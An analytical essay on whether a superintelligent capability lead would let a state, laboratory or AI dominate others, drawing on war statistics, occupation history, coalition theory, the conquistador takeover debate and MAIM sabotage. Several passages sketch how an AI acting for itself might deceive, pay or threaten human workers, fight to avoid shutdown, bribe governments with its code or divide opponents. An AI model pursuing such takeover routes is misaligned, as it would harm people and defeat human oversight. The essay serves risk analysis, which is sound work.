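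The Third Army Corps, one of Ukraine's best formations, wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of the year. Its commander told Reuters that infantry now does only 10 percent of the tasks it did before drones became widespread (*Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, The Jerusalem Post). But ground robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. This is a serious limitation for an occupier, because its police have to search houses.

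People still operate and repair these robots. Reuters found mechanics preparing them in a workshop near the front and operators driving them with handheld controllers from a command center. There seems to be no public count of how many people each robot needs.

InternetUA's *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (2026) reports that the number of Ukrainian units using ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. Monthly missions rose from 7,511 to 14,059, so the average unit carried out about 64 in January and 61 in May. Almost all the growth came from adding units. Unless the units got smaller, a mission took about as many people in May as in January.

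The other figure is more encouraging for proponents. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, which mostly fly drones, make up 2.5 percent of the country's military personnel and are credited with 35 percent of hits on enemy targets, according to Радіо Свобода's *Сили безпілотних систем*. If the armed forces number about 880,000, as President Zelensky said in early 2025, these units have about 22,000 people. The comparison somewhat overstates what they achieve on their own, because it leaves out the people who build and deliver the drones and the troops who hold the ground they fly from.

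The spread of drones has not let Russia shrink its army either. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) describes Russia's expansion of a separate branch for unmanned systems. Yet Farrell's *Putin signs latest decree increasing Russian military staff* (2026) reports that a September decree added about 15,500 people to the authorized size of the military, the fourth increase of the year.

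How much labor robots save depends on how many people they need behind them. Suppose a job takes *N* people, robots take over a share *f* of it, and every person they replace requires *s* people to operate, repair and supply the robots. The number of people still needed is

*N* × (1 − *f* + *f* × *s*)

If robots took over 80 percent of the work done by the 500,000 people in the Iraq calculation, the occupier would still need 500,000 people if *s* were 1, although fewer of them would be in danger. If *s* were 0.1, it would need 140,000. If robots did 95 percent of the work and *s* were 0.02, it would need about 34,500. Ukraine's robots have mostly moved people out of danger, and the figures from Ukraine do not yet show a large fall in *s*. Better AI could lower *s* by letting one operator supervise many machines or by removing the need for an operator.

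A smaller force may be no less able to refuse orders. If 40,000 operators and mechanics did the work of 400,000 soldiers, each one who walked out would remove as much force as ten soldiers. But a ruler can choose 40,000 people more carefully than 400,000, and pay them better. An operator at a screen may also find it easier to fire on a crowd than a policeman who can see his neighbors in it.

### Whether the ruler needs people to work

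Whether a ruler needs the population itself matters even more than who carries out his orders. In 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. They had plenty of soldiers, but they wanted coal, and German miners and railwaymen refused to dig it or move it for them. The French had to bring in their own railwaymen and at first got much less coal than before the occupation. The resistance ended in September, after the German government had helped destroy its currency by paying the strikers.

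The Cherokee had no such leverage. The United States wanted their land in the Southeast, not their labor, so a strike would have been pointless. The Cherokee won a case in the Supreme Court, and more than 15,000 of them signed a petition against removal. The army still forced them west in 1838, and thousands died.

An actor that needs a population's labor still needs its cooperation. It can threaten people into showing up, but it is harder to threaten them into working carefully, reporting problems or having good ideas. An actor that does not need their labor may escape this constraint altogether. Most governments in history have needed it, because they lived off taxes and drew their armies from the people they ruled. Rulers with oil have needed it less, since foreign workers can pump the oil and foreign customers pay for it.

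AI could move many more rulers into the second position. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, work and soldiers, and that this dependence would weaken as AI took over the work. Strikes, which Chenoweth thinks recent movements have neglected, would then lose much of their force even if organizers revived them.

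A ruler with a robot army would still depend on other people. The robots need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and as long as people run the power stations and factories, those people can refuse to provide them. The ruler would depend on these workers instead of soldiers. That dependence could even be more concentrated, since a few thousand engineers at a chip plant would be harder to replace than the same number of riflemen. The ruler would escape it only when machines could also supply and repair the machines, and nothing in Ukraine comes close to that.

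How much the holder of a superintelligent advantage needs other people depends on its aims as well as its technology. A state that conquers a neighbor for its engineers, or wants it as a working ally, needs the neighbor's people however many robots it owns. If it wants only a mine or a stretch of coast, it might do without them. An AI acting for itself would have to deceive, pay or threaten human workers until its machines could maintain themselves. After that, a general strike would not hurt it. People could still blow up its power lines, but they would have to be willing to die in the attempt.

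## Resolve and legitimacy

Rebels and small nations have often been willing to die rather than submit, but most of those who fought a much stronger enemy lost. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted 200 such wars since 1800. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces and halved the stronger side's total, because great powers have commitments elsewhere. He kept the wars in which the stronger side still led by at least five to one. It won 71.5 percent of them, but its record got steadily worse:

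| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% |

Some of the losses may have been stalemates or unfinished wars, which Arreguín-Toft counted as defeats for the stronger side in an earlier article, also called *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001).

Multiplying people by soldiers also makes poor, populous countries look strong. Michael Beckley argues in "The Power of Nations" (2018) that a country has to feed, police and protect its people before it can use anything against a rival, so its power depends on its net resources, meaning what is left after those costs. His rough measure is GDP multiplied by GDP per person. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy in 1870 was almost twice the size of Britain's, but that its output per person was only a sixth as high.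 Beckley's measure makes Britain about three times as strong as China, which fits Britain's victories in the Opium Wars.

Beckley found that net resources predicted the winners of great powers' wars and disputes more often than gross measures did. Some of the upsets in Arreguín-Toft's count may therefore have been won by the side that was actually stronger. Vietnam was a real upset, since the United States was far ahead of North Vietnam by either measure. A capability lead should raise net resources a great deal, because AI workers add to output without needing schools or pensions.

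Strong countries beat weaker ones more often than most people think, because their defeats are famous. Even a list that includes obscure wars leaves out many easy victories. Arreguín-Toft counted only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, which excluded the American invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989.

Lists of wars also leave out every dispute in which the weaker side gave in without a fight. In an essay, IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, asks why a side that is clearly going to lose does not give in at the start and avoid the losses of a war. Many weaker sides do give in. If the weaker side gives in to 80 of 100 demands and fights over the other 20, and the stronger side wins half of those wars, the stronger side gets its way 90 times even though its record in war is only 50 percent.

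Strong states do badly with open threats too, succeeding about a third of the time according to *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025). But the same bias affects this figure, because governments that would give in easily often do so before anyone threatens them. The people who hold out against a much stronger actor are unusual, and a superintelligent actor would face the same kind of people.

### The side with more at stake

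Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, tried to explain why the weaker side sometimes wins by looking at what each side stood to lose. The Vietnamese and Algerian rebels faced occupation but could not invade the United States or France, so the wars were "total" for the rebels and "limited" for the great powers.

A limited war competes with everything else that a government wants to spend money and lives on. As casualties and taxes rise, more people ask what the war is for, and the quarrel over it becomes another burden. Soldiers also begin to ask, and in the last years in Vietnam, American troops mutinied, deserted in large numbers and sometimes murdered officers who sent them on dangerous patrols. Rebels do not need to win battles as long as they survive and keep inflicting casualties and expense.

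France had ruled Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. After the Vietnamese took up arms in 1946, it could not keep control with nearly 200,000 troops. Only 3 percent of the French forces there fought at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but losing that battle left the government politically unable to send more. In Algeria, the French army broke up the rebels' network in the capital and the rebels never regained the military initiative, but France still gave up the war within four years.

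Mack blamed the structure of these conflicts, not poor generalship. If he is right, a superhuman general would have won more battles in Algeria but would not have made the French care more about Algeria.

His argument also predicts when the strong will persist. The Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, believing both times that its own security was at stake. White settlers in European colonies were in some ways more formidable opponents than the much stronger mother country, because they had their own survival to defend. An AI acting for itself might resemble the settlers. If it expected humans to shut it down after a defeat, it would have as much at stake as they did, and no voters to grow tired of the war.

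Arreguín-Toft objects that strength is a poor guide to how much a state cares. Britain, for example, fought two tiny Boer republics in southern Africa because it thought they threatened the sea route to India and therefore the empire. He also argues that if the weaker side wins because it cares more, its success rate should not have risen over two centuries in which the gap in power stayed about the same.

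His own explanation is strategy. A direct approach is meant to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, is meant to destroy the enemy's will to fight. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76 percent of the wars. When their approaches differed, the weaker side won 63 percent, and the wars lasted almost twice as long.

Mismatched approaches rose from 5.9 percent of the cases in 1800–49 to 22.2 percent in 1950–98. But if the win rate for each type of war had stayed constant, that shift would have lowered the stronger side's overall win rate only from about 74 to 67 percent, and it actually fell by 39 points. Most of the decline needs another explanation, and one candidate is the spread of nationalism. That would revive Mack's argument in a different form, since nationalism makes people care more about who rules them.

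Arreguín-Toft's theory offers proponents more hope than Mack's does, because a better mind should be better at choosing a strategy. He notes that armies cannot change approach easily, since their equipment and training are "not fungible". Robots that needed only new software might change much faster. But the approach he expects to beat guerrillas is what he calls barbarism, which includes murdering civilians and putting them in concentration camps. A government might refuse to follow an AI's advice to do this, however sound the AI's reasoning was.

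### What a capability lead would change

Mack's argument fits into a simple inequality. A side fights on as long as

*p* × *V* > *C*

Here *V* is what the stake is worth to that side, *p* is the chance that fighting on will secure it, and *C* is the expected further cost. Suppose that a foreign power is fighting rebels for a province. The province is worth 10 to the power and 100 to the rebels, in whatever units measure the costs:

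| | *p* | *V* | *p* × *V* | *C* | Fights on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign power without AI | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 8 | No |
| Rebels against that power | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Foreign power with AI | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Rebels against the AI | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 60 | No |

The AI reverses both decisions by changing the likely losses and the chances of success, although the province is worth as much to each side as before. So resolve is not an absolute barrier. Mack himself points out that most people in Nazi-occupied Europe found surrender more viable than resistance, at least until the war turned against Germany.

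The result depends on how large *V* is. If the rebels believed the power would kill them after they surrendered, *V* might be 1,000. Even a 0.2 chance would then be worth 200, far more than the cost of 60, and they would fight on. In occupied Europe, Communists often led the resistance, and for them surrender meant extermination.

Better weapons and plans do not directly reduce how much people care about their land, religion or independence. The stronger side can still affect *V* through its demands and behavior, often by accident. According to Mack, French repression in Algeria mobilized the population against France, which the militants had been unable to do.

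Coercion also depends on what targets expect to happen after they give in. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a coercer must convince the target both that it will punish refusal and that it will hold back if the target complies. Pauly thinks coercion often fails because targets expect punishment either way.

A large capability lead would make this problem worse. Its holder could break a promise whenever it liked, and everyone would know that. A government asked to give up one province would have to consider whether the next demand would be for the capital. The holder could make its promises more believable by withdrawing forces or letting others inspect its AI, but that would give up part of its advantage.

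A superintelligent lead would help the stronger side most by reducing its losses and expenses in war. In 1969 Henry Kissinger wrote that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose", but this holds only while those losses and expenses outweigh what the war is worth to the stronger side. If robots did the fighting and few citizens died or paid higher taxes, a government could keep fighting for decades, and the guerrillas might survive all that time without winning.

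### Why legitimacy makes ruling cheaper

A ruler who defeats a rebellion still has to get people to pay their taxes. The sociologist Max Weber thought that habit, self-interest and affection were too unreliable to support a government by themselves, so every ruler also tries to encourage people to believe he has a right to rule.

That belief saves money. Suppose a government imposes a curfew on 10 million people. If 2 percent break it on a given night, the police have 200,000 cases to deal with. If 30 percent break it because they reject the government's right to impose it, the police have 3 million, 15 times as many. Northern Ireland had almost nine times as many security personnel per inhabitant as the United States has police. This gives a rough idea of the saving in practice, though Northern Ireland also had an armed insurgency.

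The psychologist Tom Tyler measured the effect of legitimacy in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later, about how often they did things like speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who considered the authorities legitimate reported breaking the law less. Their view of the authorities' legitimacy predicted this better than their estimates of the chance of getting caught. That view depended more on whether the police and courts treated them fairly than on whether they got the result they wanted.

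These results come from people's own accounts of minor offenses in a city where hardly anyone disputed the government's right to exist, so they may not carry over to an occupied country. They do suggest that an AI official could earn some legitimacy by being patient, consistent and impossible to bribe.

The political theorist David Beetham set a higher standard in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). He considers power legitimate if the ruler acquired it and uses it according to the rules, ruler and ruled share beliefs that justify those rules, and the ruled show their consent. An incorruptible AI administration could follow its own rules perfectly, but a conqueror got his power by breaking the previous rules, and good administration gives people no reason to think that he should make new ones.

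AI could also make legitimacy less necessary. In the curfew example, a system that cut the cost of each case to a fifteenth would let the rejected government spend no more than an accepted one spends without AI. This works for rules that a camera can check, but less well where a government needs people to use their judgment or volunteer what they know, because it cannot easily tell what they are holding back.

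### Afghanistan, Iraq and messages nobody trusts

Weisiger argues that the political limits on military power would survive the arrival of AGI and might even grow. He does not blame the American failures in Afghanistan and Iraq on a lack of military capacity, and he points out that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. Even a state with a reliable nuclear monopoly might therefore fail to win everyday disputes.

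Proponents can question what "capacity" includes. The United States could defeat any force that stood and fought, but it had too few troops in Iraq by the rule of 20 per 1,000 residents, and it often could not tell rebels from bystanders. If a shortage of troops or information caused the failure, AI might fix it. Jeffrey Friedman found that troop density had little relation to success, which counts against the troop explanation. The information explanation is harder to dismiss, and two wars are too few to separate the effect of poor information from that of a lack of legitimacy.

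Weisiger expects suspicion of AI propaganda to harden resistance. This suspicion would hurt an occupier most when the occupier was telling the truth, because coercion depends on assurances, such as a promise of amnesty, that work only if the rebels believe them. The persuasion experiments support part of this claim, since a short warning about AI cut its effect on opinions by about half. They did not show that suspicion made anyone more hostile, and nobody has tested that on people under occupation.

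### Settling for less than government

Some proponents reply that the holder of a capability lead may not want to govern anyone. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan separates aims that a strong state can achieve by "brute force" from those that depend on the target's compliance. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* reports that, in her data on major powers' military interventions, brute-force interventions lasted 15 months on average and 75 percent succeeded. Interventions that needed compliance lasted 36 months, and fewer than half achieved their main aim.

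The Iraq War that began in 2003 involved both kinds of aim. According to the University of Georgia, Sullivan sees overthrowing Saddam Hussein as a brute-force aim, while ending the sectarian violence and building support for the new government required Iraqis to cooperate. World Politics Review's *Under the Influence* describes a similar result from Sullivan and Michael Koch's study of 126 wars fought by great powers since the Second World War. The great powers almost always succeeded in overthrowing a government or defending an ally, but fewer than a third of their attempts to impose political change succeeded.

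This reply therefore holds for the lower steps of the ladder. Disarming a rival or seizing territory requires no consent, although the rival's nuclear weapons may prevent it. But great powers can already achieve most such aims by force without AI, at least against weak opponents. A capability lead would add more if it let its holder achieve them against another great power.

Stopping after the overthrow is also difficult, because someone has to run the country. If the new rulers are hostile, the victor has to overthrow them too or start governing. An actor that wanted only to destroy a rival's laboratories would not have to govern. It could withdraw afterwards and return whenever the rival rebuilt them, though it would need to find them each time.

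### Cheap, precise force

Proponents also argue that AI would remove the sacrifices that made great powers give up their wars. Mack provides some support for this. American bombing created more refugees in Laos than in Vietnam, but it caused far less controversy at home because the government kept reporters out of the battle zones. A war that used no conscripts and killed few of the great power's own soldiers might attract as little attention.

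The United States has already fought in roughly this way. Its drones struck targets in Pakistan from 2004 to 2018 without risking a pilot, and American opposition to the strikes never came close to opposition to the Vietnam War. The strikes killed many al-Qaeda leaders, but Washington neither sought nor gained control of the districts where those leaders had lived.

Precision could also keep *V* from rising. In a study published in 2013, Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai surveyed 2,754 people in 204 villages in mainly Pashtun parts of Afghanistan. People whom the Western coalition had harmed supported it less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban did not increase support for the coalition. An AI that never killed a bystander would avoid much of this loss of support, although the Afghan results give no reason to think that it would win the foreigners any new support.

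Of the aims on the ladder, cheap and precise force helps most with holding territory, since it lets the holder stay and makes resistance look hopeless. It would help with governing to the extent that the ruler's demands were simple and visible. A population that has given up fighting may obey a curfew and still teach its children that the rulers are thieves. That population might rebel again if the AI failed or a rival learned to jam it.

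### Buying acceptance

A superintelligence that made its owner enormously rich could pay people to accept its rule. Todd Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) suggests why payment might work where threats fail. A weak state that gives in to one threat gets a reputation for giving in, which invites more threats. In Sechser's model, even a state that cares about its reputation will give in if the stronger side offers enough compensation or demands less. But military strength makes it harder for the stronger side to know how much compensation is enough.

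An AI might estimate the price better, but a rich owner could also overpay without needing an exact figure. French concessions in Algeria were too small and came after the rebels had raised their demands. Arreguín-Toft found that conciliation, which includes bribes, amnesties and political reforms, affected the outcome of only eight asymmetric wars, or about 4 percent, including the British war in Malaya. But no government in his data could have offered every household a large income for life, so his finding is weak evidence about an owner who could.

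Some people will not give up what they hold sacred for any amount of money. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals. Participants who regarded the disputed issues as sacred became angrier and more supportive of violence when money was added to a deal, and less so when the other side made a symbolic sacrifice. An AI might be good at finding such a sacrifice to offer, but the concession that mattered most might be for the occupier to leave.

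Most people are not rebels and do not regard every public question as sacred. Generous payments could plausibly get them to tolerate a foreign government, much as oil money helps the Gulf monarchies keep their subjects quiet, and that tolerance would be enough to govern. A ruler who relied on payments instead of legitimacy would have to keep paying, but the cost might be trivial for an owner whose machines produced almost everything.

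Willing support, at the top of the ladder, requires something that neither force nor money supplies directly, but that may develop over time. Most states began in conquest, and an owner whose costs were close to zero could wait several generations. The English eventually stopped seeing the descendants of their Norman conquerors as foreigners, but the Poles still wanted their own state in 1918, after 123 years of Russian, Prussian and Austrian rule.

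## Coalitions against the leader

Even if a conqueror can wait several generations for acceptance, foreign governments may not give him the time. States can balance against a stronger actor, which means trying to stop it from dominating, either by building up their own forces and copying its methods or by allying with other states. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that hegemony, the dominance of one state over the others, had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". If he was right, a capability lead would cause other states to balance against the leader.

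### Why coalitions fail

Stopping a dominant power helps every state it threatens, including those that did nothing, so each is tempted to free ride. Suppose ten states face a leader, and each would lose 100 if the leader won. Each state that resists gives up 30 and lowers the leader's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If all ten resist, the leader cannot win, and each has given up 30 to avoid losing 100. But a state's contribution reduces its own expected loss by only 10 (0.1 × 100), so it does better to stay out whatever the others do. A neighbor that expected to lose 400 would reduce its expected loss by 40, so it would resist even alone.

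*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) adds that states often can't tell which rival to fear. In 201 BCE Rhodes and Pergamum, two small Greek powers, asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon, who was closer and looked more dangerous. Rome defeated Philip in 197 and controlled Greece by 146. A government that feared American AI might make the same mistake by relying on Chinese AI, or the reverse.

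The leader can also make side deals. Around 734 BCE, Damascus and Israel tried to force King Ahaz of Judah into an alliance against Assyria. Ahaz sent the Assyrian king silver and gold and asked for protection. Assyria destroyed Damascus and Israel within about a dozen years, and Judah became its vassal. In China, Qin conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BCE. Qi, the last to fall, stayed out while Qin conquered the other five. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, Qi's chief minister was taking bribes from Qin.

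*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that an AI acting for itself could send copies of its code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. All governments would have an interest in refusing, but each would have to worry that another had accepted.

### The record outside Europe

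Waltz's theory grew out of modern European history, in which coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tested it on other places and periods, with eight case studies spanning more than 2,000 years. These included Assyria and its neighbors, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

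Hegemonies formed repeatedly. The scholars also checked whether states had at least tried to balance, since a theory could correctly describe how states behave and still fail to predict who wins. *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), one reader's notes on the companion book, reports the editors' conclusion that balancing played a role only about half the time. A later review of four books, described in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, found that strong versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence. A weak version, in which states feel pressure to balance but may not achieve it, might be consistent with the evidence.

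Qin took about 135 years to get from its first major reforms to its final victory, so its rivals had several generations to copy those reforms, but they still lost. Kaufman and colleagues point out that reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt powerful people inside it, who resist them.

They also emphasize how well a rising state can administer what it conquers. If each conquest supplies the resources for the next, the leader soon outgrows any coalition. AI might help by providing cheap officials, but only to the extent that it also overcame the resistance of the conquered. The arrival of new powers from outside the system works against the leader. Russia and later the United States entered European politics from its edges and helped defeat states that were too strong for their neighbors. No undiscovered great power is left to do the same to the leader in AI.

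Hegemony in these studies means effective control over another state's foreign policy. That is a much lower standard than governing its people. Chinese emperors, for example, largely left Korea to run its own affairs. The cases are therefore good evidence that coalitions can fail to stop a leader, but weaker evidence that the leader can then get whatever it wants.

Whether states form a coalition against a leader also depends on what the leader seems to want. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied five centuries of alliances and found that coalitions against would-be hegemons were common in Europe, but coalitions against the leading naval power were much rarer. These became fewer and smaller as the naval power grew stronger, and more states allied with it than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers want access to markets more than they want their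 rivals' land. A country that sold AI services to everyone and claimed no territory might look more like nineteenth-century Britain than Napoleon's France, and so face fewer opposing coalitions.

In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that once power is concentrated beyond a certain threshold, the usual constraints on the leading state mostly stop working (reviewed in Stuenkel 2015). France's foreign minister said in 1999 that his country's entire foreign policy aimed at a world with several centers of power, but France remained an American ally. No alliance of great powers went to war to stop the United States in Iraq or Afghanistan, but it failed in both, so a leading state can fail for reasons other than opposition from a coalition.

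### How much is enough

A small group with a superintelligence would have a harder task than a superpower, because it would start with almost nothing. In her guide to Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantages, Katja Grace estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output. Its budget would grow to the equivalent of $10 trillion, about an eighth of what the world produced in 2014. A thousandfold gain would give the team $1 trillion, less than the world's armed forces spent that year.

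Grace also noted that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, so rivals should be improving almost as fast.

The required gain shrinks as the project grows. A project that spends $100 billion needs only a hundredth of the gain in Grace's example, and a superpower needs even less. The argument is therefore stronger against a takeover by a laboratory or a lone AI than against dominance by the United States or China.

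One of Grace's readers objected that nobody needs most of the world's output to dominate the world. An AI could aim at a small, important part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or it could steal what others produce. It could also break up the cooperation of its opponents, as the Italian Mafia did when it ran legitimate businesses, controlled part of the police and disabled the rest.

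Christiano thought that AI looked better suited to production than to war or theft. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to get away with stealing everyone else's. He did see one route to sudden dominance. If AI research abruptly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. The change would have to surprise almost everyone, because otherwise others would have invested in AI research too.

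### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo rejects the idea that a conqueror has to be stronger than everyone else combined. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he describes three conquests by small European forces in the early sixteenth century:

| | Afonso de Albuquerque | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Key ports around the Indian Ocean | Aztec Empire | Inca Empire |
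| Dates | 1506–13 | 1519–21 | 1532–72 |
| European soldiers | Usually about 1,000 | About 500 at first | 168 at first |
| Local help | Allies in regional conflicts | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the end | Inca generals and puppet rulers |
| Epidemic? | No | Yes, from 1520 | Yes, before he arrived |

Cortés landed in Mexico with 13 horses and a few cannons. He made allies on the way to Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital of more than 200,000 people, where he took the emperor hostage in his own palace. When a Spanish force twice the size of his came to arrest him, he defeated it and took the survivors into his army. The Aztecs then drove him out of the city with heavy losses. He took refuge with the Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Aztecs, and returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and a huge native army.

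In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo models military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. The conqueror offers himself as someone to rally around, beats one rival at a time, and uses the allies from each victory in the next battle. Better weapons helped the Spaniards, but many of them swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was nearly as good and more comfortable. Kokotajlo attributes much of their success to planning and diplomatic skill, which he thinks they gained from earlier conquests. An AI with a modest advantage in these skills might advise one side in a human war and end up in charge of it.

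Matthew Barnett, who also writes about the future of AI, answered that the main cause was disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off a civil war, and estimates of the share of Incas who died run from 60 to 90 percent. In Mexico, the epidemic destroyed the Aztec army's chain of command. In Africa, disease worked against the Europeans, so they failed to conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century, even though many African states were no better armed than the Aztecs.

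Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no such help. He argued that if smallpox had killed nine-tenths of an empire 10,000 times the size of the invading force, the survivors would still have outnumbered the invaders 1,000 to one. He also pointed out that Cortés had captured the emperor and found his main allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. Barnett rejected the arithmetic, arguing that a society that loses most of its people and leaders loses much more than a proportional share of its ability to fight. After reading three histories, Kokotajlo withdrew his caveat about chaos and disruption. The timing of the epidemic shows that disease can't explain Cortés's first successes, but disease may still explain why the Aztecs couldn't recover from them.

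Another objection is that the victory may have belonged largely to Cortés's native allies, who by Kokotajlo's own account made up 98 percent of his army. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk, drawing on the book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, stressed that Mexico's peoples were hostile to one another and looked for partners against the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans were balancing when they used a small foreign force to bring down the Aztecs. Like the Greeks who had used Rome against Macedon, they found that they had helped a worse threat. For a long time afterwards, the Spaniards ruled through local nobles and collected the tribute that the Aztecs had collected.

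Kokotajlo denies that he picked only successes. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find a similar case nearby, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. But he was looking for another conqueror, and when someone asked him about failures, he could only roughly guess how many expeditions had starved in the Americas. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. He had the same kind of weapons and plenty of experience, but he found no rich empire with resentful subjects. In 1513, Afonso himself failed to take Aden, the port near the mouth of the Red Sea.

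The Spanish conquests therefore refute the claim that a conqueror must begin with most of the world's resources. They are much weaker evidence that a modest lead in skill is enough, because the Spanish relied so heavily on divisions among their opponents. Those opponents had also never heard of Spain, whereas governments today spy on one another's laboratories. An AI seeking human allies against other humans, as Cortés allied with the Tlaxcalans against the Aztecs, would be dealing with people who had read about that alliance.

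### Copying and pooling

The Incas did begin to learn from the Spaniards, but too late to retake the capital. Manco Inca, a puppet ruler who rebelled in 1536, wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and his men learned to use captured horses and guns.

Rivals might copy AI much faster. What a model has learned is stored in a file of numbers called its weights, and a thief with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the research. As IAPS points out, though, a country with fewer chips may not be competitive even with the same model, because it could not run as many copies.

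In late 2026 the best openly released models, which are mostly Chinese, are some months behind the strongest American ones. Anyone with enough computers can download and run the open models. The leading companies also have better unreleased models, so the real gap may be wider.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the pace of progress. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, and a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's 20 to 30 year lead over Iraq in 1991. A follower close behind would also speed up, so it might stay six months back, but those six months would represent more progress than before.

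In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. He expects discoveries to take years to test and manufacture, so no single moment will let one side dominate. That would give rivals time to copy each advance. This year's AI results in mathematics suggest that some fields can move very fast. This fits his point about unevenness, because a proof doesn't have to be manufactured.

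Weaker countries could also pool their efforts. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions proposals for an international AI laboratory modeled on CERN, the European physics center, but says policymakers are less interested in them than in a national project. Ten countries with a mediocre model each would still lack an excellent one, so they would have to put their chips and researchers into a single project. They would also have to trust the country that hosted it, which could itself become a leader they feared.

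### Sabotage before the lead matures

A rival that cannot catch up may try to slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state losing the race would fear for its survival whether the leader controlled its superintelligence or lost control of it. They say the state would therefore sabotage the project, and that the leader, expecting this, would not try for a monopoly. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

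The saboteur could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a model's training or blackmail an insider. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centers' cooling and power supplies, and finally bomb the data centers. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is the cited precedent for the covert stage. The leader would struggle to protect its data centers, because those above ground have no defense against hypersonic missiles and building one underground takes three to five times as long.

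Sabotage largely avoids the free-rider problem because one determined state can carry it out alone. A leader therefore has to deter every state that might try. States might still hope that another will do it and suffer the retaliation.

Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to attack, because no obvious threshold separates ordinary progress from dangerous progress. A state that expected an attack might also race faster, hoping to reach superintelligence before it came. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and a mistake could start a war. He adds that MAIM rests on a constant threat to strike first, unlike Cold War deterrence, which rested on each side's ability to strike back.

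Leaders may also fail to take the danger seriously. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing, but acknowledge that this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States has accepted a risk of nuclear war before, over the missiles in Cuba.

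Oscar Delaney of IAPS breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability, using the United States as the leader:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

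Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The numbers are one analyst's judgment, but they help show where people disagree. Delaney argues against the second claim that the United States could add computing power in steps too small to provoke a response. He also gives the counterargument that unclear limits can deter, as when Russia avoids some flights near NATO territory because it doesn't know exactly which ones would get a jet shot down.

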